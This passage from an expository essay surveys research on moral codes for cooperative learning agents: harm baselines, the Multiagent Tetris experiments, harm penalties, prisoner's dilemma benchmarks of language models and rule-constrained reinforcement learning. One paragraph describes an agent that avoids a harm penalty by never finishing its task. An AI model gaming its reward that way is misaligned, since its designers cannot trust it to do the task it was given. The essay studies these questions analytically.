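People can also consent in advance to a risk. A trip to the supermarket is as likely to help any given person as to harm them, so in expectation nobody is worse off and the driver is better off. On this view the trip is justifiable to everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Everybody in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian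 or a patient, so everybody's chances improve, yet buying the ambulance seems wrong. Because that intuition concerns killing, it gives much less reason to stop teammates from agreeing, before the game starts, to accept small losses that will even out.

The remaining reply is that the driver does not *do* the distant harm at all. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that we may blame an arms trader for a murder but do not blame every supply chain that made it possible. MacAskill and Mogensen concede that the word "doing" sounds wrong when other people's choices come between the act and the harm, but they don't think this settles the moral question. In their version of the arms case, the trader should refuse to sell weapons to a dictator even though the dictator will then buy them from a competitor.

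You can also harm someone by keeping still. If an earthquake throws you on top of somebody who then can't breathe, staying where you are kills them. Jonathan Bennett, who devised that example, proposed a general test in which you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about your behaviour that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. By this test, staying motionless can count as making something happen, so sitting at home may be no safer than driving. Critics reply with the case of Henry, who lies daydreaming while dust settles and closes an electric circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. By Bennett's test, Henry kills Bill, but most people would say he let Bill die.

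MacAskill and Mogensen say they are not fully confident that their argument favours immobility. They prefer to avoid that conclusion by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the distant future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Actions with that aim have expected long-run benefits that can be weighed against the long-run harms. Few defenders of ordinary constraints will welcome this duty, since it leaves people almost no room to live their own lives.

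If all 17 placements in Tetris damage a teammate, then by Bennett's test the agent did not make the damage happen, because the damage can be explained without knowing which placement the agent chose. The code of Alkoby and colleagues still forbids all 17. The two disagree because they compare the outcome with different baselines.

### Worse than before, or worse than otherwise

Suppose a teammate's affinity is 10. The agent's default move, the one it would make if it didn't steer, would leave the teammate at 6. The agent instead chooses a placement that leaves the teammate at 8.

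Alkoby and colleagues compare the teammate's score with its score on the board before the move. By that measure the teammate has lost 2 points, so simple morality forbids the placement. A code that used the default as its baseline would permit it, because the teammate is 2 points better off than under the default. The default baseline can also be the stricter one. If the default would have raised the teammate to 13, a code with that baseline would count a placement that raises it only to 11 as harm, while simple morality would not.

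Philosophers call the second comparison the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, express it as a formula for the expected harm of a decision:

expected harm = average of max(0, outcome under the default − outcome under the decision)

The maximum sets every gain to 0, so one person's benefit cannot cancel another's loss. In MacAskill and Mogensen's thought experiment, somebody can earn a dollar by rolling magic dice that will either kill one person or save one, with roughly equal chances. Rolling leaves the expected number of deaths about the same, but the expected harm, compared with not rolling, is about half a death.

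A fixed default also ensures that every state has a permissible move. Taking the default action can't leave a teammate worse off than the default would, so it is always permitted, however large the team. How well the rule protects teammates depends on the default. If an agent's default were to grab whatever it liked, it could do nearly anything without harming anybody by this standard. The dictator's arms trader could likewise claim to do no harm, since the victims would have been no better off if he had refused.

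Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list three baselines that earlier work on side effects had compared: the state at the start of the task, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would result if it did nothing just now. The starting state is the easiest to record, but using it makes the agent responsible for anything that has got worse since, including through other people's actions. Comparing with doing nothing since the start avoids this but requires simulating everything that would have happened. Comparing with doing nothing just now requires only one step of simulation but leaves out earlier damage. In a world where nothing changes unless the agent acts, all three baselines give the same answer for its first action.

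Some philosophers reject a single baseline. Charlotte Unruh defends a hybrid account, on which a person is harmed if they are worse off than at an earlier time or if their well-being is negative. The teammate that falls from 10 to 8 is harmed on this account, whatever would have happened under the default. So is a teammate that rises from −10 to −8, because it is still below zero. A team code based on this account would therefore need a meaningful zero on each member's scale, which simple morality does not require. Critics object that the hybrid account misclassifies temporary benefits and cannot explain why death is a harm.

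### Harm as a cost in the reward

Outside a game, nobody can observe the outcome of the move an agent did not make. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem for decisions such as medical treatment. They define the harm rate of an action as the share of people who end up strictly worse off than they would have under a reference action. In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but each time it leaves two of the four worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time produces a total of 29 and lowers the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

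The method first estimates the rate at which each action harms people in a given condition and subtracts β times that rate from the outcome. A standard learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the best adjusted outcomes. The weight β sets how much of the outcome the designer will give up to avoid harm.

The estimate depends on an assumption about how strongly a patient's results under the two treatments are correlated, which no one can check with data. Suppose surgery is 2 points better than medication on average, and each outcome has a standard deviation of 3. The formula of Li and colleagues then implies that surgery harms about 32% of patients if the two results are unrelated, but only about 7% if they have a correlation of 0.9 because the same people do well either way. Each patient receives only one treatment at a time, so the records look the same in both cases. Li and colleagues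 recommend trying a range of correlations.

They tested the method on 8,916 simulated HIV patients with monthly records over five years. Assuming no correlation, they estimated:

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.06 | 27% |
| Learned, β = 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Learned, β = 7 | 5.10 | 7% |

With β at 7, the policy gave up 16% of the outcome and avoided about three quarters of the harm. Training and evaluation used the same estimated harm rates, so this is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

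The setting also differs from a team. One decision-maker treats many patients, and no patient's treatment affects another patient. The decision-maker has no interests at stake, and the patients never act. Still, the method shows what happens when a penalty for harm becomes a prohibition. Li and colleagues describe a version that maximises the outcome while keeping total harm under a limit. If outcomes follow a bell curve, as their formula assumes, every action other than the reference action has some chance of harming somebody, unless its outcome and the reference action's outcome vary exactly together. A limit of zero would then permit only the reference action, so the decision-maker would again be paralysed.

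Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had put a price on harm between agents in 2021. Most earlier methods for avoiding side effects looked at what an agent's actions did to its own future abilities. In the basic version of theirs, the reward for the agent's final step is

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × the others' expected return from the state it leaves behind

where γ is the usual discount for later rewards. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the weight of self and others. With α₂ = 0 the agent is selfish, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward. The designer chooses both numbers.

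They tested this in a small grid world in which each agent needs wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory to build a box. A selfish agent left with the key. With any positive α₂, the agent returned the key, and at higher values it also carried extra materials to the factory for its successor. Beyond a certain point, the first agent lost at least as much by helping as the second gained, so raising α₂ further no longer increased their total.

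A second experiment put both agents in the grid at the same time. The first agent now received a share of the other's reward at every step, and the second followed a fixed routine. With α₁ = 1, the results were:

| α₂ | First agent | Second agent | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | uses the key first, then returns it |
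| above 1 | −33 | −25 | lets the other go first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ is above 1/90. Letting the second agent go first loses the first 8 points and saves the second 8, so it is worthwhile only if the second's points count for more than the first's own. Simple morality would make the first agent return the key no matter how many points it lost. If the code also counted later effects and took standing still as its baseline, the first agent would have to let the second go first too, because the code gives no weight to the agent's own losses.

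Caring for one agent can hurt another. In another example, agent 2 loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden, which lies on the shortest path to the exit. Agent 1 walks around the garden when its coefficient for agent 2 is low, but when the coefficient is 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too. Simple morality would forbid the fence if it counted agent 3's detour as damage. It would require agent 1 to stay out of the garden but not to keep others out.

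The closest example to the veto in simple morality involves a doll that several agents want to play with. The first agent has to decide where to leave it. If the agent maximises the others' average return, it moves the doll close to most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it moves the doll closer to whoever is furthest away. Under the version that only deducts for losses, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would hurt one agent.

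Penalizing harm can even produce a mild form of paralysis. Since the agent is penalized for the harm it leaves behind only when it finishes, it may do better by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step has a negative reward, later rewards are not discounted and the task can always be completed.

All of these examples come from small grids in which the designers knew what every agent wanted. Mohamed and colleagues have since trained agents to estimate each other's rewards. Differences in reward scale between agents, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge, remain a problem for any method that penalizes harm, because the penalty has to be measured in some agent's reward units.

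## Permissive morality: no limit beyond the joint goal

Simple morality can block a move over one lost point, but permissive morality allows every move, even one that takes 20 points from a teammate and benefits nobody. This does not itself encourage selfishness, because a code that permits everything gives an agent no reason to choose one move over another, so that reason has to come from the agent's reward.

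In one training condition, Alkoby and colleagues gave their agents feedback only on whether a move was permissible, not on whether it was effective. The agents chose at random among the moves they expected to be permissible. Under permissive morality, this meant choosing at random among all moves, without regard for the team's interests or their own.

### When only rows count

An agent that also learns about effectiveness picks the move it expects to help the team clear rows, and the permissive filter never rejects it. Suppose agent 2 has a red block. It can clear a row, which adds a net two red-green pairs to the board, or put the block against two blue ones and clear nothing. The first option lowers agent 2's affinity by 4 and raises agent 1's by 2. The second does the reverse. A selfish agent 2 would take the second option, but a permissive agent trained to clear rows takes the first because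 it ignores both agents' colour preferences.

Alkoby and colleagues write that codes in their game can range from "considering only one's own preferences" to never going against a teammate's. None of the four codes they define is at the selfish end of that range. Permissive morality is outside the range, since agents following it consider nobody's preferences.

Ignoring colours doesn't have to hurt anyone. If each of the three kinds of mixed pair turns up ten times, agent 1 ends with 10 − 10 + 20 = 20 points and agent 2 with −20 + 20 + 10 = 10. Both do well only because of the numbers in the preference table. A third player that lost a point for every mixed pair would end with −30, and the team would still play the same way.

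### When each agent has its own reward

The same code has very different results if each agent earns a private reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, with agent A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both learn by trial and error to defect. They end up with 1 point each, a total of 2 out of a possible 6. If the joint goal is the highest total, the team misses it, although neither agent has broken its code.

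Global, relative and simple morality would have stopped the agents from defecting, because all three forbid A to defect whether or not B already has. If both agents are cooperating and A defects, A gains 2 points and B loses 3. If B has already defected and A follows, A gains 1 and B loses 4.

That second prohibition has a drawback when the game repeats. Suppose B cooperates in the first round and then copies A's previous move. Over ten rounds, A earns 14 points by always defecting (5 + 9 × 1) and 30 by always cooperating, so even a selfish learner has a reason to cooperate. Garrido-Merchán points out that mutual cooperation can become an equilibrium (an outcome in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour) if the agents' moves depend on earlier rounds. Permissive morality lets B defect in response to a defection, which the stricter codes forbid.

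### When everyone gets the same payoff

In the one-round game, the highest total and the best result for the worst-off agent both point to mutual cooperation, while the only equilibrium is mutual defection. A small change makes all three criteria disagree. Raise the payoff of a lone defector from 5 to 7:

| Outcome | Total | Worst-off agent | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 3 | no |
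| One defects | 7 | 0 | no |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | yes |

If each agent instead receives the total rather than its own points, both get 6 when they cooperate, 7 when exactly one defects and 2 when both defect. Having a single defector is then the best outcome by any of the three criteria. It gives the highest sum, and the worst-off agent gets 7. It is also an equilibrium, because switching would leave the defector with 6 or the cooperator with 2.

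This holds whenever all agents receive the same payoff, as in a common-payoff game. If each of n agents receives u, the sum is n × u and the smallest payoff is u, so the outcome with the largest u maximizes both. No agent can gain by moving away from that outcome, since no other outcome pays more. Garrido-Merchán describes this as the only reward structure in which the word "optimal" is unambiguous.

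Agreement about the best outcome does not guarantee that the agents will reach it. Suppose two agents simultaneously choose one of two rows to work on. The team scores 4 if both choose the lower row, 2 if both choose the upper row and 0 if they choose different rows. Both choosing the upper row is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would reduce the score to 0. Garrido-Merchán calls this remaining problem equilibrium selection.

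The criteria also agree partly because the shared payoff omits how many points each agent earned individually. In the game with a lone defector, one agent earned 7 points and the other earned 0. Once both receive the total, each has a payoff of 7, so the inequality no longer affects the worst-off criterion.

### Where a permissive code makes sense

Sometimes that omission doesn't matter. The colour preferences in Multiagent Tetris are only entries in a table, and nobody suffers when an affinity falls, so a team whose only goal is to clear rows can ignore them without loss. Permissive morality is also the easiest of the four codes to use. It requires no information about teammates' preferences and no common scale for comparing them, and an agent always has a permissible move, however large the team.

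Alkoby and colleagues note in a footnote that a designer could place a wider morality over a team's code by further limiting the actions available to the agents. A permissive team would then resemble a soccer team whose players may do anything within the rules of the game to score.

This arrangement is only as good as its list of prohibited actions. Alkoby and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an agent helping someone feed a family considers taking a bribe. If bribery is not on the list, a permissive agent will take the bribe whenever that is the most effective move. The stricter codes would help only if the bribe hurt a teammate.

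The main objection to permissive morality is that a shared score does not reflect a loss to one member. If the team clears twelve rows in each of two games, but Agent 1 ends the first at +10 and the second at −40, both games earn the same reward. No amount of training on that reward would teach the team to prefer the first game.

Among people, such losses may eventually affect the joint result. A builder whose wishes never count may leave the crew, and the house then takes longer. But this effect comes late, and only if the builder is able to leave. The players in Multiagent Tetris cannot leave, so if a designer wrongly judges their preferences to be trivial, the score will not show the mistake.

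### Language models with private payoffs

The argument so far applies to agents that learn only from their reward. Agents built on large language models start with habits from earlier training, so they might treat each other decently even when the rules permit anything and decency isn't rewarded. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, May 2025) tested this with nine models in the prisoner's dilemma and in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pool.

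Each game had a plain version and three with a moral context. In one, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, competing companies could violate users' privacy, and in the third, they could sell an environmentally harmful cleaner. Suppose 88 customers want to buy a cleaner. If both companies use the safe formula, each sells to 44. If one switches to the harmful formula, it sells to 66 and the other to 22. If both switch, the resulting scandal cuts the market to 60, and each sells to 30.

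The prompts gave the agents no explicit goal. Their opponents in the main experiments always cooperated or always defected, so defecting always paid more and never provoked retaliation. Backmann and colleagues measured cooperation as the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated or, in the public goods game, the share of its money that it contributed. They scored payoff from 0% for the worst available choice to 100% for the best:

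| Model | Cooperation, plain | Cooperation, moral context | Payoff, plain | Payoff, moral context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 67.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 79.4% | 49.3% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 80.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 17.8% | 30.1% | 81.6% | 68.6% |
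| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 93.6% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 99.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 100% | 91.5% |

Every model cooperated more when the prompt described a moral context, and the average cooperation rate rose from about 17% to 41%, but no model cooperated consistently. Cooperating always had the lower payoff, so the payoff columns show almost the same result in reverse and are not separate evidence.

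Most models cooperated the most in the contract scenario, where a business partner bears the loss, and the least in the privacy scenario, where outsiders do. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treat partners differently from competitors. Of the three scenarios, the contract scenario is the most like a team. All models cooperated less when low earnings could put them out of business.

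Low cooperation did not always reduce the pair's joint earnings. In the public goods games with a moral context, the players split their combined contributions equally, with nothing added, so a contribution moved money from one player to the other without changing the total. Similarly, the first company to switch to the harmful cleaner took 22 customers from its rival, but the total number of customers stayed the same, so global morality would permit the switch.

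Newer models differ from each other even more. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks and counted how often each model chose the action that leads to the highest total. In one of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The models averaged 47% across these dilemmas, with Grok 4.1 Fast at 2%, GPT-5.2 at 59% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 98%. They averaged 100% in a small set of scenarios without a conflict of interest.

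The models also had trouble with stag hunts, scenarios in which the best outcome is an equilibrium but a safer, worse equilibrium also exists. They chose the action that leads to the best outcome in 57% of them. The choice of welfare criterion hardly affected these results. In 90% of all scenarios, the same outcome was best whether measured by the total payoff, the payoff of the worst-off player or a product of the players' gains.

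*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) cites studies of the prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated 20% to 50% of the time. Every language model tested either cooperated far more than people or did not cooperate at all. A simple reinforcement learner in the same repeated game cooperated in 42% of rounds, so private rewards do not always drive a learner to full defection within the length of a test.

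A single cooperation rate may also be weak evidence about a model. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that studies often measure cooperation with only one set of payoffs, which makes it hard to separate the model's tendencies from the effect of those payoffs.

The wording and layout of the prompt also affect cooperation. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds with the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 used above, and described the game in neutral terms, in moral terms or in terms of risk. The largest difference in cooperation between any two descriptions was 19 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 9 or less for three other models. Layout had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when instructions to maximise its long-term payoff and look for weaknesses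 in its opponent were written as a paragraph, but in only 23% when essentially the same instructions were written as a bulleted list.

Backmann and colleagues found that paraphrasing their prompts made a difference of only about 2 points, but they checked just two models in two configurations. A designer who relies on a model's good default behavior instead of a moral code would have to test that behavior in the exact form in which the team will run. Tests against fixed opponents may not be enough, because the same change of layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, compared with 75 against a copy of itself.

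## Teaching a code to the agents, and what it cost in the Tetris experiments

Permissive morality needs no teaching, since it forbids nothing. Under the other three codes, an agent has to find out which moves its team rejects. Alkoby and colleagues have a teammate who knows the code watch the agents play and press a button when a move breaks it, instead of programming the code into them. The agents learned to obey when these objections reached them on a separate channel, but obeying seems to have greatly hurt their play. According to the figures in one version of the paper, teams that followed any code with prohibitions cleared almost no rows.

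### Learning from approval

The method builds on TAMER, Knox and Stone's framework, which replaces the late rewards of the task itself with a person's reactions:

1. The agent makes a move, and the person signals approval or disapproval within moments.
2. The program stores the situation, the move and the signal as an example.
3. A learning algorithm fits a model to the examples. The model predicts how much the person would approve of any move in any situation, including moves the person has never seen.
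4. On its next turn, the agent makes the move with the highest predicted approval.

Step 3 is supervised learning, the same kind of task as predicting house prices from past sales. It works because the person already looks ahead when judging a move.

Human feedback is more frequent than a reward for cleared rows but less accurate, because people misjudge moves and get tired of judging them. Because TAMER agents learn quickly, Alkoby and colleagues measured only the first ten games.

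### Two models and a filter

With one button, a person can't tell the agent that a move is good for the score but unacceptable to the team. STAR, the researchers' extension of TAMER, adds a second button for permissibility. The agent then learns one model that predicts a move's effectiveness, which can be any number, and another that predicts whether the move is permissible.

Suppose an agent can put its block in three places:

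| Placement | Predicted effectiveness | Predicted permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| left | 9 | no |
| middle | 7 | no |
| right | 4 | yes |

The agent first picks the left placement because it has the highest effectiveness, but the filter rejects it. The filter also rejects the middle, so the agent places the block on the right. It would do the same if the left placement had an effectiveness of 900, because the filter doesn't account for how much the team gives up.

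After each move the person gives more feedback and the models improve, but the filter can take much longer to stop blocking harmless moves than to stop allowing forbidden ones. If it allows a forbidden move, the person objects and the agent learns from that. But the agent never makes a move that the filter blocks, so nobody can tell it that the move was fine, and the error goes away only if feedback on similar moves happens to change the prediction. Alkoby and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but it follows from the design.

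They give two reasons for treating effectiveness and permissibility differently. With a yes-or-no verdict, the agent does not have to trade one against the other. They also regard goals and social limits as independent, and argue that a designer should be able to represent them in different forms. Most earlier approaches used the same form for both because that makes the calculations easier.

### Four ways to pass on the feedback

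To test whether the second button was worth having, Alkoby and colleagues compared four designs. The instructions and the buttons were the same in each. Only the information that reached the agents differed:

| Design | What the agents receive | What they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | both judgements, on separate channels | the most effective move that passes the filter |
| Blended | both judgements, merged into one signal | the move with the best merged score |
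| Effectiveness only | judgements of effectiveness | the most effective move |
| Permissibility only | judgements of permissibility | any move that seems permissible, at random |

The effectiveness-only and blended designs both use the original TAMER. In the effectiveness-only design, the trainer considers only the score. In the blended design, the trainer also considers what the agents do to each other and has to express both judgments through a single feedback signal.

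The blended signal loses information because two different kinds of move earn the same feedback:

| Move | For effectiveness | For permissibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| effective and permitted | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| effective but forbidden | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| useless but permitted | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| useless and forbidden | −1 | −1 | −2 |

An agent with this feedback can still identify a move that is both effective and permitted. When no such move is available, it can't distinguish clearing a row at a teammate's expense from harmlessly wasting a block. The filter avoids this problem by preventing the agent from making the forbidden move.

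Equal weights cause the tie, so a designer could break it by giving permissibility more weight. If permission added 3 points and prohibition subtracted 3, the effective but forbidden move would score −2 and the useless but permitted one +2. In general, if a permitted move gains w points and a forbidden one loses w, the permitted move always scores higher when 2w is larger than the greatest possible difference in effectiveness. The failure of blended feedback in Tetris is therefore evidence against weighting the two judgements equally, but not against every weighted sum.

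### What the agents did

The three versions of the paper report different experiments. The version of September 2018 gives the share of impermissible moves that agents made under blended feedback. The definitions allow two simple predictions of these shares. One is the part of the plane of gains and losses that each code forbids. The other is the part it forbids of the six possible moves that add exactly one mixed pair:

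| Code | Impermissible moves, blended feedback | Share of the plane | Share of the six one-pair moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 34.14% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Global | 33.48% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Relative | 17.58% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Permissive | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The plane predicts a ratio of 2 : 2 : 1 : 0, and the measured ratio is about 1.9 : 1.9 : 1 : 0. An agent that created one mixed pair at random on each move would have broken the codes about as often as the trained agents did, to within a percentage point. Neither comparison is in the paper.

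That suggests blended feedback taught the agents little or nothing about the code. The match could be a coincidence, though, because most blocks touch several neighbours, some touch only their own colour, and the moves in a real game need not be evenly spread. A failure to learn the code would explain why the agents seemed to obey relative morality twice as well as the other two, since relative morality forbids about half as much and an agent that ignores it breaks it half as often.

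In the version of November 2018, Alkoby and colleagues compared all four designs. The rows for parallel and blended feedback are averages over the four codes:

| Design | Rows cleared per game | Impermissible moves |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | 1,118.6 | over 30% |
| Blended | 385.5 | about 25% |
| Parallel | 281.38 | none |
| Permissibility only | 0 | – |

Parallel feedback was the only design that produced both cleared rows and full obedience to the code. Blended feedback reduced impermissible moves only slightly, and the team cleared about two thirds fewer rows. Agents that received feedback on permissibility alone were not rewarded for filling rows, and random placement never filled one.

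The last version covers only global and simple morality. It adds an upper bound on the number of rows a team could clear in each game using only permissible moves. The parallel team improved on both measures as it played, and in the last three of the ten games its score came close to the bound and rose and fell with it. Like the team trained on effectiveness alone, the blended team cleared many rows and made many impermissible moves. Under simple morality, those two teams cleared so many more rows than the others that Alkoby and colleagues left them off the graph to keep it readable.

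From this they conclude that agents can learn a code "without damaging their performance given the permissibility constraints". The last four words limit the comparison to teams that obey the code. The team did nearly as well as such a team could, but this doesn't show how much better a team free to take any action would do.

### How many rows a code costs

In the November 2018 results, teams with parallel feedback cleared an average of 281.38 rows a game, almost exactly a quarter of the 1,118.6 rows cleared under effectiveness only. The average over four codes would be about this if one team matched the effectiveness-only figure and the other three cleared no rows.

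There is a good reason to expect something close to that. Under permissive morality the filter never rejects a move, so a parallel team should play just like a team trained on effectiveness alone. If it also cleared 1,118.6 rows, the rest follows by subtraction:

4 × 281.38 − 1,118.6 = 6.92

The teams trained with global, relative and simple morality would then have cleared about 7 rows a game in total, or a little over 2 each. Alkoby and colleagues do not make this calculation. It subtracts one large number from another, so a small error in the assumption changes the result a lot. If the permissive team had cleared 10% fewer rows than the team trained on effectiveness alone, the other three would have averaged about 40 rows. If it had cleared 20% fewer, they would have averaged about 77. Even then, the codes with prohibitions would have reduced the team's score by more than nine tenths.

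Blended feedback also leaves the ranking of moves unchanged under permissive morality, because every move gets the same bonus for being permitted. For the other three codes, the same subtraction gives an average of about 141 rows under blended feedback, so the agents that half ignored the code seem to have cleared far more rows than the ones that obeyed it.

Tetris magnifies such differences. On a standard board ten squares wide, a row takes two and a half blocks, so 1,118.6 rows correspond to a game of about 2,800 blocks. A team that clears two rows on a board 20 rows high has no space left after about 56 blocks. An agent that has to put a block in its third-best place may leave a hole that keeps a row from filling. The pile then rises, leaving fewer good places for the next block. So a code that made each placement only a little worse could still end the game very early. The same code might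 lower the team's score much less in a task where mistakes didn't build up.

### How far the figures reach

If the upper bound in the last version is accurate, the code caused most of the lost rows, and better learning couldn't recover them. Alkoby and colleagues do not describe how they computed the bound. Demaine and colleagues proved that the true maximum is hard to find even in ordinary Tetris. A bound based on the teacher's own play, with the forbidden moves removed, would show only that the agents had copied their teacher well.

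The teacher was a researcher in some experiments and a program in others. The program followed a fixed policy, which removed the fatigue and changes of mind that TAMER is supposed to tolerate. Alkoby and colleagues acknowledge that the policy was not optimal, but argue that this doesn't matter for studying permissibility. It matters more for measuring how many fewer rows a team clears under a moral code, since an unconstrained team might be able to survive with a mediocre teacher when a constrained one could not.

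All the results come from two agents with one preference table. Agents with weaker or more similar tastes would have more moves open to them. Every design also played the same ten games, with the blocks in the same order. That makes the comparison fair, but one set of ten games can't show how much the results would vary with other blocks.

The November version normalised the scores by the best game, so readers can see whether a team improves but not how many rows it clears. This makes it easy to miss how much a code lowers a team's performance.

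The definitions for two agents don't support the same version's claim that global morality is "much more restrictive" than the other codes. Global and simple morality forbid equal shares of the plane and equal numbers of one-pair moves, and agents under blended feedback broke them almost equally often. If red-green and red-blue contacts are equally common, global morality forbids no more of the placements that clear no row than simple morality does, whichever agent is playing.

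The claim could still hold for moves that clear rows. Suppose agent 1 clears a row and the board loses, on balance, one green-blue pair and one red-green pair. Agent 1 loses 3 points and agent 2 gains 1. Simple morality permits the move because the teammate is better off, but global morality forbids it because the total falls by 2. Since the team's score depends on moves that clear rows, global morality might lead the team to clear fewer rows than simple morality does, even if it forbids no more moves overall.

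### Later methods that keep the rule apart

Other researchers have since separated rules from goals in different ways. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an agent a reward for its mission and write the norm as a logical formula. In their example, a robot looks after an elderly person. The reward makes the robot finish the medication, shower and breakfast quickly. The norms cover what the reward leaves out, for instance that breakfast usually follows the shower and that the person may linger over her coffee. Makarova and Abbas think that trying to express all this in numbers is full of pitfalls. They also cite proofs that some common goals can't be expressed as a single numerical reward.

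Their norms can include probabilities, such as "with a probability of at least 85%, reach the goal without touching the hazard first". The method starts from a policy that satisfies the norm and goes through the states one at a time. In each state it discards the actions that would make the probability too low, then picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward. It changes the policy only if the reward improves.

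Makarova and Abbas prove that this procedure ends with a policy that obeys the norm and that can't be improved by changing the action in any single state. A better policy may still exist if reaching it requires changes in two states at once. In a grid with six states and the 85% norm, the basic method got stuck on a policy of this kind. They then let the method sometimes choose randomly among the permitted actions. It did best when it chose randomly 40% of the time, finding the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. The method obeyed the norm in these tests, but it struggled to find the best policy even in a tiny world. The designer also has to write the formula and supply the probabilities of what each action leads to, whereas the agents in Tetris learn their code from examples.

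A filter can also fail if the agent learned its goal without the filter. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, trained a simulated delivery robot in a world with two bridges, where a person permanently blocked one bridge. Without a filter, the robot learned the shorter route across the blocked bridge. Dargasz then switched on a filter that stopped it from pushing people into the water. The robot kept trying to enter the same bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 attempts. When it trained with the filter from the start, it learned to use the other bridge and made all 1,000 deliveries without pushing anybody.

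The agents in Tetris learn both models together, so their filter is in place from the start. But they learn what counts as effective from the teacher, and the scripted teacher's policy was fixed in advance. If that policy was designed only to clear rows, the teacher may have approved of leaving a gap for a red block even where the code would later forbid any agent from placing one. Some of the lost rows could then be due to advice suited to a team without a code.

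### Rules over a whole game

The filter in Tetris checks one move at a time. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) set a limit for a whole episode (one complete run of a game). They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or eats animals. In one of their three tests, killing a harmless animal counted as a violation, and the agent did this in 95% of episodes when it had no rule.

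The method multiplies the episode's reward by a factor that stays near 1 while the agent is within its budget of violations and drops to nearly 0 beyond it. It also subtracts a small penalty for each violation. With a budget of one kill, an episode with a reward of 35 and one kill scores about 34 points, and the same episode with two kills scores about −2. Since the calculation applies to each episode separately, the agent can't make up for a bad episode with several good ones.

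Singh and colleagues compared this with two methods that put a price on each kill. One kept the price fixed. The other raised it whenever the average number of kills exceeded a target of 0.5 per episode and lowered it when the average fell below that. At similar rewards, the agents behaved as follows:

| Method | Average reward | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
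|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adjustable price | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed price | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues see the fixed-penalty agent's higher reward as an advantage for it in the comparison. But that agent also killed nearly twice as often per step as the budget agent, so its bad episodes partly reflect a greater willingness to kill for reward. The adjustable-penalty agent is a closer match to the budget agent, and the budget's advantage over it is small. The advantage was larger in a second test, which limited how much wood an agent may take. The budget agent exceeded that limit by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the adjustable-penalty agent, although one of the training runs in that test collapsed. Each method had only three runs, all in one game.

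The methods were indistinguishable on average reward and average violations. Avoiding nearly all kills reduced each method's reward by about 16%, far less than obedience seems to have reduced it in Tetris. An agent in Craftax that isn't allowed to kill animals can grow plants for food, but a block in Multiagent Tetris that mustn't touch a certain colour may have no good place left. The reward lost by following a rule therefore depends heavily on what else the task allows.

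### Penalties for language-model agents

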